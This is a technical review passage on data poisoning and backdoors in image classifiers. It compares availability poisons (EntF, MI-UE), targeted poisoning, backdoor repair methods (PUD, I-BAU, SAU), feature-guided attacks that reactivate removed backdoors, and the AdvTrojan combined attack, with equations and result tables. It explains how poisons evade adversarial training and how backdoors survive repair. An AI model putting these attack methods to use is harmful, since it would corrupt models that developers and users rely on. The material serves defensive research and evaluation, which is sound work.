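Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of ε + η, which is 0.3 in the example, is both necessary and sufficient in this problem. They also show that a budget of 2ε is sufficient for any data distribution and any poison of size ε. A test-time attack can move an image by up to ε from the original, and the poisoner can move the training copy by up to another ε, so the attacked image is never more than 2ε from the poisoned one.

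Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same effect, but milder. They trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them at test time with perturbations of up to 8/255, the same limit they used for the poison.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Hypocritical poison | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical poison | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

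At the usual budget of 8/255, the poison lowered robust accuracy by 11.6 points but raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. Raising the budget to 14/255, 1.75 times the size of the poison, restored the robustness. Clean accuracy was then 8 points lower than for the poisoned network trained at 8/255, but only about 2 points lower than with adversarial training on clean data. TRADES worked best at a budget of 12/255, with 79.63% clean accuracy and 47.83% accuracy under AutoAttack.

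Robust accuracy also fell and clean accuracy rose on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. By contrast, the older availability attacks that Tao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by at most 2.2 points. A developer who does not know how large the poison is would have to run adversarial training in full at several perturbation budgets, and would need clean images to compare the resulting networks.

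This attack also depends on the attacker controlling nearly all the data. When 20% of the training images were clean, the poisoned network had 43.66% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 50.63% for a network trained entirely on clean data. Training on only the clean images from that 20% gave 37.99%, so including the poisoned images still improved robustness. With 80% clean images, the poison had almost no effect.

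### Poison that works at equal budgets

Researchers had generally assumed that availability attacks could barely reduce clean accuracy once adversarial training used the same perturbation budget as the poison. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* with an attack called EntF, for entangled features. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31 points. They calculate that this is seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data.

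EntF makes the classes harder to tell apart. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), one version pushes each image's internal features away from the average of its own class, and the other pulls them towards the average of the nearest different class. This is compatible with the theorem in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, which guarantees little when the worst-case loss on the poisoned data is high. That loss stays high if images of different classes share features that survive the training attack.

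*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares EntF with older poisons and with the paper's own method, MI-UE, on CIFAR-10. MI-UE gives images of the same class very similar internal features. All the poisons in the table have a budget of 8/255, and the columns give clean accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training with different budgets. Robust error-minimizing poison is a version of Huang and colleagues' method that uses an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations.

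| Poison | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimizing (Huang and colleagues) | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| EntF (Wen and colleagues) | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
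| MI-UE (Zhu and colleagues) | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training at 4/255 defeats the first two attacks but not the robust error-minimizing poison, which fails once the budget reaches 6/255. EntF hardly affects an ordinary network. With adversarial training at 8/255, it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points in this test, while Wen and colleagues reported a drop of 13.3 points. MI-UE is the only one of these attacks that does serious damage at every budget. At 8/255, it lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by 14.5 points compared with training on clean data.

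Zhu and colleagues argue that availability attacks work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for poisoned ones, a measure of how much one set of features reveals about the other. They reject simple shortcuts as a full explanation because some effective attacks use perturbations that a linear classifier cannot easily separate by class. Across the attacks they compared, larger drops in accuracy tended to accompany larger drops in estimated mutual information, with a rank correlation of 0.78. A correlation across so few attacks does not establish the cause, but poison designed to reduce mutual information was stronger.

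The accuracy drop reported for a new poison can also include the drop that adversarial training causes on clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under PGD-based adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on the original images. The implied baseline of 96% looks like ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images typically lowers accuracy by about 10 points, so the poison may account for only around half of the gap.

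A developer concerned only with availability attacks may do better with another defence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, compressing the training images as JPEGs brought accuracy above 80% for every poison they tried it on, including 81.35% for MI-UE. AVA, another defence designed for unlearnable examples, reached 86.18% against MI-UE, nearly 16 points more than adversarial training at 8/255. These defences are not meant to make a network robust to PGD at test time, so a developer who also needs that robustness would still have to consider adversarial training.

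### Protecting a single chosen image

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to assign a chosen test image x_t the wrong label y_t. The attacker looks for altered training images x_p that solve

$$\min_{x_p}\;L\big(\theta(x_p),\,x_t,\,y_t\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$$

The sum covers the whole training set, including the poisoned images. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network for every small change to the poison, so attackers use approximations. Feature-collision attacks alter correctly labelled images of one class so that their internal features are close to those of the chosen image, and the network learns to place the chosen image in that class. Gradient matching alters the poisoned images so that training on them changes the parameters in the same direction as training on the chosen image with the wrong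 label would. Gao and colleagues' adaptive backdoor attack used the same principle.

The theorem about availability attacks limits only the average loss, so it does not guarantee that any particular image is protected from targeted poisoning. One wrong answer among 10,000 test images changes the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. PGD training may still help, because small changes to a training image have less effect on the features of a robust network.

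Geiping and colleagues adapt adversarial training by replacing the PGD examples with simulated poison. In each training step, the program splits a batch of images into two groups. One group stands in for the attacker's chosen images, and the program picks a wrong label for them. It then perturbs the other group so that training on it would lead the current network to give the stand-ins that wrong label. Finally, it trains the network on both groups with their correct labels. The network learns to classify an image correctly despite changes to other images, whereas PGD training teaches it to do so despite changes to the image itself.

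When Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it. The defence reduced the success rate of the MetaPoison attack from 69.5% to 10%. Where possible, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence. But most of these figures rest on only 20 trials, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

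Their most detailed comparison with PGD training uses a feature-collision attack on a pretrained network. Only the last layer is retrained on the poisoned data. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 minutes |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 minutes |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 minutes |
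| Simulated poison, half of each batch | 70% | 89.83% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poison, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.64% | 40 minutes |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 minutes |

PGD training at 8/255 stopped the attack in 19 of 20 trials, and training on simulated poison stopped it in 18 of 20. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 14.2 points, while simulated poison lowered it by 3.3. Matching the PGD budget to the size of the poison gave no further protection and lowered clean accuracy by another 19 points. The share of simulated poison matters a great deal, since the attack still mostly succeeded when simulated poison made up half of each batch.

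Filtering did best in this test, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test favoured filtering, because Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images, and feature collisions group those images in a way that is easy to detect. They report that for networks trained from scratch, training on simulated poison protected against gradient matching much better than filters did and reduced accuracy less than PGD training did.

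An attacker can also design targeted poison to work against adversarial training. Zhang, Song and colleagues did this with correctly labelled images, changing a small share of the training data to control the prediction for one chosen image. Geiping and colleagues' PGD result of one success in 20 trials comes from a single feature-collision attack, so it provides little evidence of how well PGD training would resist poison designed to withstand it.

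## Can adversarial fine-tuning remove a backdoor that is already in a model?

Adversarial fine-tuning can usually disable a planted trigger if the defender has some mostly clean images and uses perturbations that imitate the trigger well enough. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, it reduced the success rates of five attacks from about 99% or more to below 1.5%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the perturbation settings separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do. Disabling the planted trigger may also leave part of the backdoor in place, since other perturbations can still produce the target label after some repairs.

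### What changes once the poison is gone

The defender has a trained model and a small set of images, often about 5% of the size of the training set. Nearly all of these images have correct labels, whereas in adversarial training on poisoned data, the poisoned images keep reinforcing the network's association between the trigger and the target label. If PGD adds something like the trigger to a picture of a frog during fine-tuning, the network learns to classify the result as a frog.

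In the simplified model from the earlier sections, only the downward push on the trigger's weight remains:

$$-\,n_o\, q\, \tau$$

As before, n_o is the number of images from other classes, q is their average probability of receiving the target label under attack, and τ is the share of the trigger that PGD can draw. A set of 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images contains 2,250 from other classes. If q is 0.06, the value invented earlier, and τ is 0.03, for a patch at a budget of 8/255, the push is only about −4 per pass, but nothing opposes it. A budget of 0.2 would raise τ to about 0.2 and strengthen the push to about −27.

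Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images has τ = 0, so it does not act on the trigger directly. It can still weaken a backdoor because it changes the network's parameters.

### Do adversarial examples imitate the trigger?

For adversarial fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, PGD has to find something like the trigger without being given it. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that it does. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, making the correct label less likely without aiming for a particular wrong one. A clean network's wrong labels were spread almost evenly across the classes, but a backdoored network gave more than 40% of the attacked images the backdoor's target label. An even spread over the nine wrong labels would give about 11%.

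The pattern held for every target label and for several backdoor attacks and datasets. It also appeared when each class had its own target label. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had described the pattern.

Niu and colleagues then compared the images' features at the network's last convolutional layer. Across five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the distance from an adversarial example made for the backdoored network was 0.75 to 0.97 to the same image with the trigger, and 1.60 to 2.64 to an adversarial example made for a clean network. They conclude that adversarial perturbations and triggers tend to activate the same neurons.

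This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features in its last layers anyway. In a plot by Niu and colleagues, ordinary images of the target class also lie close to the triggered ones. Measuring the distance from the adversarial examples to those ordinary images would help show whether the similarity is specific to the trigger.

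They also prove a result for linear classifiers with K classes. The attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images from one class, and the classifier separates the clean images with a margin τ (unrelated to the share τ above). Let r be an untargeted adversarial perturbation and r_P the part of it that lies along P. Under certain conditions on the margin and the perturbation budget,

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\Big(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt2K}{e^{\tau}+K}\Big)^2}}$$

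More poison or a larger margin raises the right-hand side, but never above about 0.38. That is far more than chance, since a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a ratio of about 0.02. However, even a bound of 0.38 allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, so the theorem does not establish Niu and colleagues' claim that the two are "very similar". The theorem also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image, which is not true of WaNet or the input-aware attack (IAB).

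### A contrary result

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports nearly the opposite, though its experiments differed in several ways. In its CIFAR-10 tests, untargeted PGD easily fooled the backdoored networks, but the target label was among the least common results. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the attacked images were classified as the target label.

| CIFAR-10 experiment | Niu and colleagues | *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* |
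|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Clean accuracy with the backdoor | 94% to 95% | About 79% |
| Norm of the untargeted attack | L2, with checks in L-infinity | L-infinity |
| Budget | Not given in the main text | 8/255, 20 steps |
| BadNets success rate | 100% | 97.30% |
| Blend success rate | 100% | 83.98% |
| WaNet success rate | 99.50% | 60.29% |

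The norm alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Niu and colleagues report the same pattern with L-infinity attacks and with PGD. The size of the perturbation might explain it. Mu and colleagues used different attack parameters for each backdoor. If they did this for the label counts too, they may have found settings at which the target label dominates, although it does not dominate at a fixed budget of 8/255.

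The strength of the backdoor could also matter, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pulls the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability and to how steeply its score can rise. If a network gives a picture of a cat a 2% probability of being a dog and a 0.1% probability of being an aeroplane, the attacker's target, the aeroplane score would have to rise more than twenty times as steeply as the dog score for the attack to move towards "aeroplane" instead of "dog". Once the attack moves towards "dog", that probability grows and the pull gets stronger.

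A weak backdoor might not be steep enough, which would fit the WaNet result. This explanation fits the BadNets result less well, because that backdoor worked 97% of the time and the wrong labels were still spread out. The two papers' general claims therefore conflict, although both sets of measurements could be correct. Testing the same networks at a range of budgets in both norms would show how much the results depend on the attack's settings.

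The disagreement affects both detection and repair. A defender who doesn't find wrong labels concentrated in one class cannot conclude that the network has no backdoor. If few adversarial examples are classified as the target class, q in the formula above is small, and fine-tuning on them may do little to break the link between the trigger and that class.

Targeted PGD avoids the competition between classes because it raises the probability of one chosen label. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a targeted attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reached the backdoor's target label for 98.18% of images with BadNets, 96.99% with Blend and 99.07% with WaNet. With IAB, the rate was 22.34% at 8/255 and 93.63% at 32/255. The paper has no matching test on clean networks. Those are often easy to push into a chosen class too, so these rates do not show that the attack worked through the backdoor.

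### Progressive Unified Defense

Niu and colleagues use adversarial examples in a repair method called Progressive Unified Defense (PUD). It is meant to remove the backdoor and make the network robust to PGD at the same time. The defender's images may include some poisoned ones. The method first removes as many of these as it can with SPECTRE, a filter based on robust statistics, and then repeats five steps:

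1. Run an untargeted attack on each remaining image and fine-tune the network on the results with their given labels. An extra loss term keeps its predictions close to those of a "teacher" network.
2. Fine-tune on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.
3. Update the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the repaired networks so far. The previous average has a weight of 0.99 at first and 0.999 later.
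4. Look for poisoned images by comparing the teacher's predictions with those of the original backdoored network, then apply SPECTRE again.
5. Make the network unlearn the images removed as poisoned, by raising its loss on the attacker's labels. A penalty stops the parameters from changing too much.

The fourth step computes the cosine similarity between the two networks' class scores. Suppose a poisoned frog gets scores of (8, 1, 0) for bird, frog and cat from the backdoored network and (1, 7, 0) from the teacher. The similarity is 0.26. A clean frog that gets (1, 7, 0) and (1, 6, 1) has a similarity of 0.99. In a test with 500 CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets patches, this comparison and SPECTRE together found 499, while the comparison used in the earlier method found 455 and SPECTRE alone found 488.

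If all the defender's images are clean, the filtering is unnecessary, and the method reduces to running the first two steps once, without a teacher. Niu and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning.

### How well does the repair work?

Each cell in the table shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate. SIG is the sinusoidal-stripe attack. Ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning used clean images equal in number to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while PUD used a random 10% of the poisoned training data.

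| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67%, 100% | 85.82%, 6.53% | 94.20%, 1.09% | 93.34%, 1.44% |
| Blend | 94.63%, 100% | 87.53%, 11.31% | 93.98%, 0.93% | 92.01%, 0.55% |
| SIG | 94.81%, 98.96% | 87.34%, 4.14% | 93.35%, 1.39% | 92.48%, 0.31% |
| IAB | 94.65%, 99.24% | 94.00%, 8.77% | 93.01%, 1.12% | 92.32%, 0.53% |
| WaNet | 94.15%, 99.50% | 93.42%, 12.80% | 94.32%, 0.46% | 94.07%, 0.76% |

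On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning already removed most of each backdoor, so using adversarial examples lowered the attack success rate by only a few more points. They mattered much more on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where ordinary fine-tuning left BadNets with a success rate of 95.84% and SIG with 63.56%, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced these rates to 1.69% and 0.70%.

The adversarial fine-tuning results on CIFAR-10 are identical to those Mu and colleagues had published for their method with clean data. They had adjusted the perturbations to each backdoor, so the figures probably overstate what a defender could achieve without knowing the attack. Mu and colleagues also tested a version without clean data, which left BadNets with a success rate of 11.30% on CIFAR-10. PUD's better filtering reduces that problem.

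Niu and colleagues tested robustness to evasion attacks separately.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.01% | 0.01% |
| Standard adversarial training | 89.46% | 77.49% |
| TRADES | 84.81% | 71.07% |
| PUD | 92.32% | 76.13% |

PUD appears to match adversarial training with nearly 3 points more clean accuracy. These scores are not comparable with the usual ones at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This PGD test must have been easier, because standard adversarial training scores higher here than the RobustBench leader does under AutoAttack. Niu and colleagues report no AutoAttack results in the main text.

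Robustness may also depend on the backdoor. The figures in this table seem to come from the model with the IAB backdoor, since PUD's clean accuracy is the same as its result for IAB. In a separate test with Blend, PUD's robust accuracy was only 59.35%. The earlier method reached 50.64% there, and adding the teacher raised this to 56.74%. The unlearning step hardly changed robustness but lowered Blend's success rate from 1.15% to 0.48%.

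### One perturbation for every image

PUD attacks each image separately, whereas a fixed trigger works on all of them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore look for a single perturbation δ that raises the average loss over all the defender's clean images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

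The defender does not need to know the target label, because the shared perturbation δ only has to make the correct labels less likely. But when Zeng and colleagues alternated between finding δ and training the network against it, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly and varied widely across 20 runs. The standard algorithm for finding such a perturbation adds up perturbations made for individual images, which can cancel each other out. The usual parameter update also assumes that the search has found the worst perturbation, which it rarely does.

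Their method, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), corrects the update for an incomplete search. If δ(θ) is the perturbation that the search returns, the gradient it uses is

$$\nabla_\theta H \;+\; \big(\nabla_\theta\,\delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. The second accounts for how δ changes with the parameters, and it is zero when the search has reached a maximum inside the allowed region.

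For example, suppose there is one parameter, θ, and H = θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the correct gradient of the worst-case loss is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the ordinary gradient is only 0.5. The worst perturbation always equals θ, so it changes by one unit for each unit change in θ, and the correction is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Adding this to the ordinary gradient gives the correct value of 1. In a neural network, the correction is only approximate.

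Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU ran more than 13 times as fast as the most efficient of six other defences when the attacker had one target label, and that it could work with only 100 clean images. Later comparisons gave mixed results. In CIFAR-10 tests by Niu and colleagues, I-BAU left attack success rates of 2% to 17% and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Perturbations that fool both networks

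A single shared perturbation poorly imitates a trigger that changes from image to image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU), return to separate perturbations but choose those most relevant to the backdoor.

Suppose the trigger makes the original backdoored network classify a frog as a bird. If the trigger still works on the repaired network, that network must also output "bird". A perturbation that makes the original network output "bird" and the repaired network output "cat" is an adversarial example, but it cannot be a working copy of the trigger. Wei and colleagues therefore focus on perturbations that make both networks output the same wrong class.

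They prove that, if the allowed perturbations include the trigger,

$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \;\le\; R_{\text{shared}} \;\le\; R_{\text{adversarial}}$$

R_backdoor is the repaired network's attack success rate on the defender's images. R_adversarial is the share of images outside the target class that the repaired network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. For images on which the trigger originally worked, R_shared counts only wrong answers that the repaired network shares with the original network. For the remaining images, it counts any wrong answer. Reducing R_shared therefore limits the backdoor without requiring robustness to every perturbation.

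In practice, SAU uses PGD to raise both networks' losses while keeping their predictions similar. If the original network gives the attacked image x̃ a wrong label ỹ, SAU trains the repaired network with the loss

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)\big)$$

where p_ỹ is the probability that the repaired network gives that label. The loss is about 2.3 when this probability is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.1. The repaired network only has to avoid the original network's mistake. A separate loss on unaltered images maintains clean accuracy.

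Wei and colleagues used five PGD steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set, and the defender had a set of clean images 5% as large as the training set. The table gives attack success rates after repair. The LF attack uses a trigger made of low-frequency patterns.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, I-BAU | CIFAR-10, SAU | Tiny-ImageNet, I-BAU | Tiny-ImageNet, SAU |
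|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.21% | 1.53% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Blend | 13.99% | 6.14% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
| IAB | 63.36% | 1.27% | 56.12% | 0.33% |
| LF | 21.83% | 4.18% | 88.04% | 0.97% |

SAU was far more reliable across these attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 to 6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. I-BAU's results vary widely between experiments. For IAB on CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.04% after I-BAU, while Wei and colleagues measured 63.36%, even though both used a pre-activation ResNet-18 and the same amount of clean data.

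A network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many triggered images. After SAU repaired the Tiny-ImageNet network with the Blend backdoor, the network assigned the target label to almost no triggered images, but it classified only 25.27% of them correctly, compared with 50.30% of clean images. An attacker could therefore still use the trigger to cause errors.

SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to SAU's limit of 0.2 on the change to each pixel. The largest change WaNet made to any pixel in an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet, so only the CIFAR-10 trigger was usually small enough for PGD to reproduce. The limit can't be the full explanation, because a white BadNets patch can change pixels by much more than 0.2, and SAU removed that backdoor on both datasets. A faint copy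 of a patch may be enough to unlearn it, while a partial copy of a warp may not be.

### Other triggers that still work

These repair tests used the attacker's original trigger, an approach that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had already questioned in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They generated adversarial images for a smoothed version of a backdoored classifier, and a person then made new triggers from colours chosen or pieces cut from those images. Someone who had never seen the original trigger could use the new ones to control the classifier.

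*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests whether such alternatives survive a repair. Its feature-guided attack first averages the internal features of clean images and of triggered images. The difference between the averages gives a "backdoor direction" d. For each new image, the attack then looks for a small perturbation that maximises

$$-\,L(\theta,x,y_t)\;+\;\beta\,\langle \varphi(x),\,d\rangle$$

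L is the loss for the target label y_t, φ(x) is the image's feature vector, and β sets how strongly the attack follows the backdoor direction. To check that this direction was meaningful, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along it in a BadNets model. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the way to the triggered features.

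They then applied two repair methods, neural attention distillation (NAD) and BAN, to CIFAR-10 networks. BAN fine-tunes a network while perturbing its neurons. The table gives the success rates of the original trigger and of the feature-guided perturbations after repair.

| Attack | BAN, original | BAN, alternative | NAD, original | NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
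| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAB | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The original triggers' success rates mostly fell to about the 10% expected from guessing, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger. This disabled most of the triggers except IAB, but the feature-guided attack often still worked.

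However, these alternatives are perturbations computed separately for each image and model, unlike the reusable triggers of Sun and colleagues. The repaired networks were still easy to steer towards the target label. As with targeted PGD, the paper has no matching test on networks without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of that weakness came from the backdoor. Researchers have nevertheless reactivated backdoors that had appeared to be removed in earlier tests.

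Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers with correct labels did not solve the problem either. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, newly computed perturbations of 8/255 still succeeded 97.24% of the time. The procedure was weaker than adversarial fine-tuning because the researchers computed the training perturbations in advance and altered only 10% of the images. PUD recomputes its perturbations as the network changes, so this result does not show that PUD would fail too.

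The feature-guided attack has not been tested on networks repaired with PUD or SAU. If a network is truly robust on 60% of the images outside the target class at a given budget, no perturbation within that budget can move more than the remaining 40% to the target label. Measuring robust accuracy at the budget of the alternative triggers would therefore give an upper limit on their success rate, even if the triggers were unknown. The limit would not apply to larger changes, such as a visible patch.

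## What do separate tests miss when an attacker controls both training data and test inputs?

Separate tests can miss a trigger that does nothing by itself but makes a network vulnerable to small perturbations. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classified 89% of clean images and 40% of PGD-attacked images correctly, much like a normal adversarially trained network. Its accuracy fell to 0.27% on images with both the trigger and a perturbation. To find such a weakness, a tester has to attack triggered images with PGD and compare the network's accuracy with that of an unpoisoned network.

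### Why two passes do not add up

Let T(x) be image x with the trigger added, y its correct label and 𝒮 the set of allowed perturbations. A classifier f is safe on this image under each kind of attack if

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PGD alone:}\quad & f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\mathcal{S}\\
\text{trigger alone:}\quad & f(T(x))=y\\
\text{both:}\quad & f(T(x)+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\mathcal{S}
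\end{aligned}$$

The PGD test searches the area around the original image, and the trigger test checks only the triggered image itself. Neither searches the area around the triggered image. A strong patch moves an image far outside the usual PGD budget, so the PGD test may not cover any of that area.

Suppose the correct label's score is 3 points above the next highest. If the trigger and the perturbation each lower this lead by 2, either one alone leaves the label correct, but together they change it. A backdoor can also make the perturbation itself more effective. For example, the lead might be

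$$m = 3-(1+4t)\,d$$

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and d is 1 if the attacker uses the full perturbation budget. The perturbation alone leaves a lead of 2, and the trigger alone leaves it at 3. With both, the lead is −2 and the label is wrong. A test of the trigger alone would find no effect on any image, however many images it included.

An attacker who can change both the training data and the test inputs can always choose to change only one, so accuracy under the joint attack cannot be higher than under either attack alone. But the separate results set no lower limit. A network with 50% robust accuracy and 80% accuracy on triggered images could have any accuracy from 0% to 50% under the joint attack.

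### A trigger that switches robustness off

Liu and colleagues call their attack AdvTrojan. The attacker first trains an ordinary network, which PGD easily fools, and uses it to prepare two kinds of poisoned images. Some contain only the trigger, and others also contain a perturbation that fools the ordinary network. The attacker labels both kinds with that network's own predictions. Training then minimises

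$$L(\theta,x,y)+L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+L\big(\theta,T(x),C(T(x))\big)+L\big(\theta,T(x)+\delta',C(T(x)+\delta')\big)$$

C is the ordinary network's prediction, δ is a perturbation against the network being trained, and δ′ is a perturbation against the ordinary network. The first two terms are adversarial training on clean images. When the trigger is present, the last two train the network to copy the ordinary network, including its mistakes.

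Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training examples. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used a residual network and seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. The PGD budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the poisoned networks' accuracy.

| Test images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| PGD perturbation, trigger in a random position | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
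| PGD perturbation, trigger in its proper position | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |
| The same, with a perturbation made for a separate ordinary network | 10.76% | 7.73% | 1.37% |

The trigger alone did not change accuracy. In the separate tests, the poisoned networks performed almost the same as networks that Liu and colleagues had adversarially trained without poison. The last row shows that the attacker can compute a damaging perturbation without access to the finished network.

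Forcing the classifier to output a particular wrong label was harder than causing an error of any kind. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label for 52% to 87% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% to 72% of MNIST images, depending on the label.

Liu and colleagues propose that an internal signal in the poisoned network suppresses non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. Under this explanation, the trigger turns the signal off, so the network starts to use those features. Their measurements are consistent with this, since adding the trigger changed the internal features of poisoned networks much more than those of ordinary or adversarially trained ones. However, this does not show that the new features are the non-robust ones.

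The experiment also lacks a useful control, an unpoisoned adversarially trained network tested on the same combined images. The second row partly fills this gap by showing that a patch and a perturbation are not enough when the patch is in the wrong place. But a patch in the right place might cover a different part of the image, and only a test on an unpoisoned network could show how much that matters.

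Liu and colleagues say that the attacker only needs to be able to poison training data, but their training objective may require more control. It attacks only clean images when it runs PGD against the network being trained, whereas a developer doing ordinary adversarial training would attack the poisoned images too. It also uses the ordinary network's full predictions as labels, while most image datasets give one class per image. The results therefore apply most clearly to an attacker who trains the network and then shares it, which is one of the cases Liu and colleagues consider. They also tested federated learning, in which several parties train a network together, and found that one malicious participant among eleven could implant the weakness.

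Two standard backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, did badly. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is understandable because the AdvTrojan trigger does not change labels by itself. STRIP blends a suspicious image with clean ones and raises an alarm if the prediction stays unusually certain. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it missed 80% of the combined attacks on MNIST, 93% on Fashion-MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10.

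### Changing the model and the image together

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who supplies a tampered model and later perturbs the images it receives. The attacker starts with an accurate network and one chosen image, then alternates between two steps. First, the attacker uses PGD to move the image towards a wrong label. Then the attacker trains the network further on ordinary data and copies of the altered image, which makes the network more likely to give that label. The process usually took fewer than 20 rounds.

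The attacker wants to change the image as little as possible and to leave the network's answers on other images alone. Pang and colleagues found that giving up a little on one of these goals could greatly help with the other. They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, and ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in seven disease classes. On GTSRB, an attacker who changed both the image and the network could change the image by only 5% as much as PGD alone required, and do more than 48% less damage to other predictions than by changing only the network.

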